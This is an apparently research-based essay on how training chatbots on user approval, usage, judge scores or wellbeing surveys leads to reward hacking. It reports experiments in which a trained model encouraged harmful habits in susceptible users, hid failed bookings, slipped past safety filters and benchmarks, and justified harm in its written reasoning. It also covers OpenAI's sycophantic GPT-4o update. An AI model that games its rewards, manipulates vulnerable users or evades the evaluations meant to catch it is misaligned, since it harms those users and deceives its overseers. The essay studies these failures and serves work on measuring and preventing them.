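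How much the chatbot learns to act on the measurement depends on optimization pressure. With the usual penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the original chatbot, ideal training would make each behavior's new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). Suppose the original chatbot helps with preparation in 50% of conversations, cheers people up before the survey in 1%, and does neither in the rest.

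| Penalty β | Prepares | Cheers up | Gain on survey | Lasting gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 57% | 2% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 17% | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 25% | 74% | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Mild training helps users because useful preparation is common and the trick is rare. As training gets stronger, the trick becomes so common that it displaces the preparation, while the survey score keeps rising.

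Surveying the user more often helps only if the chatbot can't repeatedly cheer her up just before the surveys. Over three surveys, the lasting gain adds a total of 0.9 points, more than the 0.8 points from cheering her up once. But cheering her up before all three adds 2.4 points.

### Training on simulated users

The example assumes that the chatbot will learn the trick during training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this assumption in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using approval ratings from simulated users in four settings.

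| Setting | What happens | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Claim success, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
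| Politics | A user asks a question that reveals their politics | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and the chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, responded to them. Another language model took the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the chatbot on both using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only examples labeled good or bad, not pairs of replies to the same message. They then collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. A simpler method that imitated only the best conversations gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

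Before training, the chatbot behaved well in almost all cases, apart from some bad advice and a fairly strong tendency to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds it learned harmful behavior in every setting, and the behavior became more extreme as training went on. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for them. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory. The same pattern appeared in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

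In these first runs, every user rewarded harmful replies. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, and gave the chatbot notes on each user's character. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A chatbot can raise its average rating by encouraging only the users who are susceptible to encouragement. Suppose, using invented ratings, that susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and careful advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and careful advice 8. If 2% of users are susceptible, a chatbot that gives everyone careful advice averages 7.92, and one that encourages only the susceptible users averages 8.02. The provider sees a gain of 0.10, even though every susceptible user now gets bad advice.

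The chatbot could target susceptible users even when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible. In another run, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to tell them apart by that preference. When both groups' opening messages were identical, it had to identify susceptible users from the rest of the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and, by mistake, in 20% of those with other users, who would have preferred careful advice.

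The targeting is clearly adversarial under Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, because the chatbot's behavior depends on who is going to rate it.

### What the remedies and tests missed

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This made little difference, even when they made up three quarters of the data. They then had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and trained only on those it had not rated harmful. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one with a five-point scale for harm. Filtering often helped, but no version worked reliably across the settings.

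The filter failed for two reasons. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned from the borderline ones that remained. Slightly more indulgent replies got slightly higher ratings, and the chatbot extrapolated from these to extremely indulgent ones. In the booking and advice settings, the judge often failed to recognize the harm. The filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, even though the researchers had told the judge that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

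The researchers also ran the trained chatbots through two standard tests for sycophancy and one for toxicity, and the chatbots often scored almost the same as the original model. When only 2% of therapy users were susceptible, the differences disappeared, presumably because nothing in the test questions marked a user as susceptible. Adding safety data improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. In a summary of the work, a reader suggested including susceptible users' details in the tests, and the researchers replied that this would probably catch some of the harmful behavior, but not all of it.

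Reading the chatbot's reasoning was also a poor safeguard. When the researchers asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasons before replying, it usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. In one case it recommended methamphetamine to a user even though thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user, because "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". The researchers had never trained it on such reasoning. However, they used an extreme prompt to get detailed explanations, and they caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

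### From simulated to real users

The experiments show that training can lead a chatbot to exploit ratings where that's possible, but they can't show how often this happens in real products. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, harmful choices led to good experiences. They also used conversations of one or two turns. With up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behavior didn't increase significantly.

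The experiments also used ratings given during a conversation, not surveys weeks later. The chatbot mostly exploited ratings that its users were already inclined to give. Williams and colleagues distinguish this from more lasting changes to what users value, so the results are not evidence that training will produce response shift.

The number of real users who are susceptible is unknown. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations on Claude.ai, but a vulnerable person won't necessarily reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues suspect that the number of examples matters more than their share, and at 100 million conversations a day, one in 300 would be over 300,000 a day.

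In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart emoji from users. They then trained two chatbots on a combination of this heart score and scores for helpfulness and safety, giving the heart score a weight of 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts increased by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher weight, compared with a version trained without the heart score.

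When a chatbot was trained too hard on a score based on users' heart reactions, it started adding closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly, so this resembles cheering someone up just before a survey. It is fairly direct evidence that training on real reactions can teach a chatbot to create the moments that prompt them. The affectionate goodbyes may not have harmed anyone, but the extra hearts they attract are a poor measure of how useful the conversation was.

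Han and colleagues had good reason to trust their reward model before they trained on it, because its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But nobody had trained those versions directly to earn hearts, so Han and colleagues couldn't tell from the correlation what direct training would do.

Williams and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback also learned to mislead human raters about factual and programming answers. They expect ordinary users to be easier to exploit than these raters, because a chatbot usually knows nothing about the individual rater but may know a lot about a user.

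### Which proxies are most exposed

| Proxy | Source of the score | Easiest ways to influence it | What makes this harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rating | The user, straight away | Flattery, hidden mistakes, a cheerful ending | The user may notice |
| Usage measure | The user's behavior | Unfinished stories, guilt about leaving | The user has other things to do |
| Conduct score | Usually a judge model | Phrases or habits that the judge overrates | The user's mood and loyalty don't affect the judge |
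| Outcome report | The user, weeks later | Lower expectations, a changed scale, loyalty, selective response | Passing moods fade, and credit is harder to assign |

Approval ratings are probably the most vulnerable to manipulation, because users give them right after the chatbot replies and each rating is easy to link to a particular reply during training. Usage measures are nearly as vulnerable, and the chatbot can raise them without changing anyone's opinion. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) treats replies that steer people towards prolonged or repeated use as a separate category of manipulation.

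With a conduct score, the chatbot can exploit the judge rather than the user. If the same judge grades every conversation, a habit that fools it will work with every user. The judge may also lack information that only the user has. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared answers that a model had revised with and without a user's feedback. The feedback helped the model fix more of the problems. But when the model could fix a problem only because of the feedback, judge models often preferred the answer that still had the problem. A provider that ignores users to avoid manipulation may therefore also lose useful corrections. Recent models can also sometimes tell a test from an ordinary conversation, so good conduct in a test may not carry over to real use.

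Outcome reports are the hardest to influence with a well-timed compliment. A provider can protect them further by having an independent organization send the survey on a random day, including to people who have stopped using the chatbot. This makes it harder for the chatbot to influence users' mood or control who receives the survey, but it doesn't prevent users from lowering their expectations or interpreting the scale differently, and they may still be loyal to the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues describe users who called the chatbot "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. Such a user might report that life is going well because the chatbot has said so.

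### Users and providers with aims of their own

Users can manipulate a score too. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) finds that attackers who can only give feedback on a model's replies can make it spread false information with a small amount of malicious feedback. Williams and colleagues suggest that users could also train a chatbot, deliberately or by accident, to behave harmfully only towards people with a profile like theirs.

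Users might distort a wellbeing survey out of affection for a chatbot. Suppose a provider compares an old chatbot with its replacement, using 6,300 answers for each. Fans of the old one want to keep it, so they report wellbeing two standard deviations higher than they otherwise would. About 160 such answers would be enough to raise the old chatbot's average by 0.05 standard deviations, the smallest difference the survey was designed to detect reliably. Inviting a random sample makes such a campaign harder than letting anyone respond, but fans who are invited can still inflate their answers.

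Han and colleagues also acknowledge that users' feedback is sometimes adversarial. They kept such examples in the heart model's training data and relied on the separate safety score to limit the damage. That may work against requests for dangerous replies, but the score would probably miss a false report of happiness, which contains nothing unsafe.

A public ranking run by a third party, such as the proposed AI Wellbeing Dashboard, would give providers a reason to game the measurement as well as improve their chatbots. A provider could train on the published questions or prompt users to respond only after pleasant conversations. It could also test twenty equally good versions and submit the one with the highest score, which would on average be 1.87 standard errors above that version's true level. A small company that tested only one version would tend to rank lower, even if its chatbot were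 just as good.

The publisher could recruit the respondents itself and keep half of the questions private. If a provider's scores improved on the public questions but not on comparable private ones, the provider would probably have tuned its chatbot to the public ones. But this comparison wouldn't reveal a chatbot that had persuaded its users to expect less from life, because their answers to both halves would improve.

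## Which proxies break first, and which failures can be predicted before training

Gaming of public wellbeing rankings is still hypothetical. The largest public failure of a chatbot proxy involved a simpler measure, users' thumbs-up ratings, and the company responsible has explained in some detail how it happened.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the model behind ChatGPT. Engineers test many small changes separately, then combine them into one candidate and evaluate it for launch. Reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update to GPT-4o combined changes to memory, fresher data and a new use of feedback, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

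Offline evaluations of the candidate model generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said it felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model.

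The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately could miss this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal subtracts 1 point for a flattering reply and each of three changes adds 0.4. The net score for flattery is then −0.6 with one change, −0.2 with two and +0.2 with all three, so training starts to reinforce flattery only when all three are combined.

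A causal failure best explains what happened, because agreeing with users raises ratings other than by improving their wellbeing, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments confirmed. Random error is a poor explanation, since with independent noise a better-rated model is still better on average. There may also have been an extremal failure. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so ratings may have been a fair guide until training made the model more agreeable than any earlier one. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests an adversarial failure in the narrow sense, which would require the model to flatter people more when a rating was likely.

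OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment, and outsiders can't check it. The post-mortem doesn't give the weight of the new reward, the A/B results or a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs data, so we can't tell whether the optimization was mild or strong. It's also unclear how new the signal was, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. Neither account includes data on users' wellbeing.

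Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an opt-in trial phase for new models. In its shorter account, OpenAI promised to weight "long-term user satisfaction" heavily, which may be a better target than a thumbs-up but still isn't the same as wellbeing.

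### A known direction

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had reported the same tendency in preference data 18 months earlier. The researchers used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of replies for 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. They also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which scored a persuasive reply endorsing a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

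Later work suggests that raters' preference for agreeable replies is often weak and depends on who is rating what. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade replies in three datasets. The preferences came from crowdworkers in HH-RLHF, members of the public in Chatbot Arena, and annotators from five countries in Community Alignment. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

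| Dataset | All claims | False claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena's voters are probably the most like ChatGPT's users, and they favored agreement most where it was least warranted. Any provider could run this audit on its own ratings before training on them. The audit would show whether the ratings favor agreement and in which conversations, but not how much training on them would change the model's behavior. In OpenAI's case, that also depended on the weight of the new reward and on what else was in the update. Memory, for example, may have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question increased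 unwarranted agreement in all 14 models they tested, by an average of seven percentage points.

In 2025, a well-informed developer could have predicted the direction of the failure, but not its size or timing. More specific predictions require tests on the provider's own chatbot and score.

### Regressional failure: measure twice

The provider can use past versions of its chatbot to predict how much of a gain is noise. It randomly splits each version's users into two halves, averages the wellbeing answers in each half, and correlates the two sets of averages across versions. If the correlation is r, the reliability of the full averages is 2r/(1 + r). With r = 0.4, the reliability is 0.57, so a new version that scores 0.10 above average should have a true score about 0.057 above average. The provider can record this prediction before launch and check it on a fresh sample of users.

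The estimate needs many versions. With only twelve, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.2 and 0.8. Even with a hundred, the range is 0.2 to 0.55. A provider with few versions does better to calculate the sampling error from the spread of answers between users, which it can estimate precisely.

The test can't detect errors that users share, such as a common taste for flattery, because these appear in both halves, so the April update would probably have passed.

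The test also doesn't predict how the noise will affect a reward model. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Dubois and colleagues with 25% label noise, which is about the level of disagreement in real preference data. Best-of-n made the replies worse once n passed 16. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the gains kept growing even though a third of the labels were wrong. The two set-ups differ in many ways, but a reward model trained on random errors can develop systematic ones, which asking users twice won't reveal.

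### Extremal failure: sweep through best-of-n

The next test is meant to find the point where raising the proxy score stops helping. The provider takes perhaps 200 opening messages, including many on risky subjects, and has its current chatbot draft 1,024 replies to each. For n = 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024, it picks the reply with the highest proxy score among the first n drafts. People who don't know the scores then grade the picks on a held-out measure, such as clinicians' judgement. The chatbot writes about 205,000 replies, but people have to read only 1,200. If the grades rise and then fall as n increases, as the true score did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the provider knows roughly where to stop optimizing the proxy.

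The test takes longer when the held-out measure is an outcome report, because consenting users have to talk to a best-of-4 or best-of-64 chatbot for some weeks before they can say how their lives are going.

A sweep can only find behavior that the starting model already produces. If one reply in a million tells users to stop seeing their friends, there is about one chance in five that such a reply appears among the 205,000 drafts. A long training run may draw many millions of replies, and the behavior's frequency needs to double only about twenty times to go from one in a million to nearly every reply. The provider can partly make up for this by instructing the chatbot to misbehave before the sweep, though this covers only the misbehavior that somebody thought to ask for. Sharma, Tong and colleagues prompted a model to be sycophantic and drew 4,096 replies to each misconception. On the hardest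 misconceptions, about 75% of the replies that the Claude 2 preference model chose were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge of truthfulness choosing from the same drafts.

Best-of-n can also wrongly predict whether training will make a failure more or less common. The same researchers measured how often a model repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Choosing the best of up to 32 replies with the Claude 2 preference model reduced this habit, but it became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The comparison isn't clean, because the starting models and training prompts differed. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks every reply correctly is always the best choice for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. A correct ranking may separate the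 likely replies by only tiny differences in score, which gives the training algorithm a weak signal. A good best-of-n sweep is therefore a reason to start training cautiously, but the provider still has to repeat the held-out grading during training.

### Causal failure: change one thing at a time

To look for causal failures, the provider first draws a diagram of everything in a reply that could raise the score, with arrows from causes to effects. It marks each path that reaches the score without passing through the user's wellbeing. Then it makes a version of the chatbot for each marked path, and for a few paths that do pass through wellbeing. An instruction such as "agree more readily" is usually enough to make a version without training. The provider randomly assigns users to the versions and measures the score, then measures wellbeing a month later.

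The results might look like this, in standard deviations. The numbers are invented.

| Instruction | Change in feel-better score | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Agree more readily | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| End with a joke | +0.20 | 0 |
| Help the user prepare for difficult conversations | +0.15 | +0.10 |

All three instructions improve the score, but the most harmful one, agreement, improves it most. Before paying for a training run, a provider with these results should expect it to favor agreement. The provider would need about 1,600 users per version to reliably detect the benefit of preparation, and four times as many to detect the smaller harm from agreement.

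The diagram contains only the paths somebody thought of. An instruction produces one kind of agreement at one strength, and training may produce a different kind or strength. Testing each change alone would also miss a problem that appears only when several are combined, as OpenAI suspects happened in April 2025, so the candidate that combines them needs its own randomized test.

### Adversarial failure: find where influence would pay

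A similar diagram can show where a chatbot would gain from influencing the measurement. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for the system's decision, its utility (here, the reward) and other relevant variables. Arrows run from causes to their direct effects. The system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can raise its utility by influencing that variable. This is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the utility.

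In their example, a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what he clicks on. The system can gain by changing his opinions if he would be more likely to click on the same post with the opinions he would have after seeing other posts than with his current ones.

For a chatbot trained on a survey about life satisfaction, the main chains would be:

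reply → events in the user's life → answer → reward
reply → mood when the survey arrives → answer → reward
reply → expectations of life → answer → reward
reply → whether the user responds → answers collected → reward

The provider wants only the first chain, but the diagram doesn't mark it as good, so someone has to specify which variables the chatbot may influence. The diagram then shows which chains a precaution leaves open. For example, a random survey date weakens only the chain through mood.

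The graphical test has become more precise. The criterion in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) required only a path from the variable to the utility. A user's childhood would pass that test, although no chatbot can change it. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues concluded that the earlier analysis overstated the incentives that shape a system's behavior. The newer criterion still establishes only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is.

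A diagram can also be wrong. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) gives the example of a diagram that leaves out users' hidden opinions because it includes only what the recommender observes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) adds that the right variables and arrows are often ambiguous, and that the incentive to manipulate depends on how much power the system really has over people.

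One proposed fix is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that changing the real user's opinions no longer raises its reward. But developers usually build such a model from past users' clicks. *Discovering Agents* (2022) argues that how people react to posts then still affects the reward, so the recommender may still have an incentive to change their opinions. The same would apply if a chatbot provider replaced survey answers with a model's predictions and kept updating the model on answers from users the chatbot had already influenced.

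Since a diagram can't show whether the chatbot will learn to use a path that raises its reward, the second half of the test is a trial run with simulated users who can be influenced, as in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. To test a survey, some of these users should lower their expectations when the chatbot encourages them to, and answer accordingly two simulated weeks later. The program separately records how their lives are going. If their answers improve but their lives don't, the chatbot has learned to exploit the survey. Simulated users have only the weaknesses their designers gave them, so finding no exploitation is weaker evidence than finding some.

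### Forecasting which flaw training will find

These tests reveal possible failures. Recent work tries to forecast which one will come first, and when.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on math problems, with a judge model's verdict as the only reward. The judges had known flaws and accepted certain worthless answers as correct. For each flaw, the researchers multiplied how often the model produced such an answer before training by how often the judge accepted it. They call the result, scaled to the number of answers in a training step, exposure:

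exposure = answers per step × share with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

In the main experiments, a flaw took hold in 12 training runs, and in all 12 the first flaw to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that flaw in six runs, and the model's starting habits alone identified it in two. A flaw that the judge always accepts may therefore matter less than one it accepts half the time, if the chatbot shows the second flaw far more often.

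The forecast is limited in scope. The model was small and gave these answers so rarely that the researchers had to teach it to give them more often before any flaw took hold. Exposure also failed to predict later takeovers, in which a flaw that the judge accepted even more often could replace the first one after it had filled most of the answers.

Flaws became established only on hard problems, where a worthless answer was often the only one to earn a reward. If the same applies to wellbeing scores, failures should start in conversations where good replies rarely score well, such as when a user wants support for a plan that will hurt them.

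Predicting when a failure will take over is harder. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied coding models that learn to cheat on tests, and predicted the training step at which half of a model's attempts would be cheating. Models that cheated more at the start didn't always reach that step sooner, because the order of the training problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem also affected the timing. A simulator fitted to ten training runs of a small model predicted the step for a larger model under eight new training plans. Its typical error was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five real runs of the same plan. It also ranked the plans well, with a correlation of 0.85.

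A provider could use such a simulator to choose a safer training plan, but only if it can recognize the failure when it happens. Deng and colleagues used hidden tests to distinguish working code from cheating. Chatbot providers would need a reliable way to label replies that raise a wellbeing score without helping the user, and they don't have one.

Conduct scores come closest to meeting this condition, because experts can list flaws in a judge model and test for them. Sometimes they can find a flaw just by reading the judge's rules. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for 20 values that their screening had linked to sycophancy. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. For each value, the researchers trained one model on rules that emphasized it and another on rules that suppressed it.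 After 1,000 steps, the first model agreed inappropriately more often than the second for all 20 values, by three percentage points on average. The average gap had been 0.3 points after ten steps. With 20 values chosen at random, the gap went in either direction, so kind-sounding rules don't always have this effect.

Even when a provider knows a proxy's flaws, the point in training at which a model starts to exploit them can vary a lot. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in judges that grade against written criteria, and found that models exploited some much later than others. Providers can still watch for early signs. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a score from direct probes of the model rose about 40 training steps before the model began to exploit its reward. That is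 early enough to stop a run, but the warning is only available once training has begun.

### Which proxy breaks first

Exposure also suggests that user approval will break as a proxy before a survey taken two weeks later. Suppose that out of 10,000 replies, 1,000 agree too readily, and users give 600 of those a thumbs-up. Another ten replies lower users' expectations of life, and nine of those raise the users' survey answers. Training on approval would reward 600 examples of agreeing too readily, while training on the survey would reward only nine examples of lowering expectations. The effect of those nine would also be mixed with that of everything else that happened in the two weeks.

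Approval ratings should break first, because the behavior that exploits them is already common. Usage measures will probably break soon after, since chatbots already end many replies with a question that invites another message. How soon conduct scores break depends on the judge and on how many of its flaws the developer has found. Outcome reports should take the longest to break, but they are also the slowest source of useful training feedback. This order is a conjecture, and a long enough training run could break any of the four.

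In the table, "measured" means that researchers or companies have observed the effect in people or language models, though not always with a wellbeing score. "Derived" means that the effect follows from a calculation or from how the proxy works. "Conjectured" means that the entry is a judgement based on related evidence.

| Proxy | What fails under mild pressure | What fails under strong pressure | Can the chatbot reach the measurement? | How predictable is the failure? |
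|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rating | Agreement earns more than useful criticism (measured) | The chatbot encourages harmful habits in users who reward it (measured, with simulated users) | Yes, within the conversation (measured) | Direction: well (measured). Size and date: poorly (conjectured) |
| Usage measure | Use rises with no gain in wellbeing (derived) | Whatever provokes a response spreads, such as anger (measured, on Facebook) | Yes, by giving people reasons to stay or return (derived) | Direction: well (derived). What people will respond to: poorly (conjectured) |
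| Conduct score | The judge overrates some features, such as length (measured) | A flaw in the judge replaces the task (measured, in math) | It can influence the judge, but gains nothing from changing users' survey answers (derived) | First flaw: well, if somebody has listed it (measured, in math). Effect on wellbeing: poorly (conjectured) |
| Outcome report | Noise and missing answers exaggerate the gain (derived) | Users expect less or use the scale differently (conjectured) | Yes, but only through lasting influence on the user or on who responds (conjectured) | Shrinkage from noise: well (derived). Changed standards: poorly (conjectured) |
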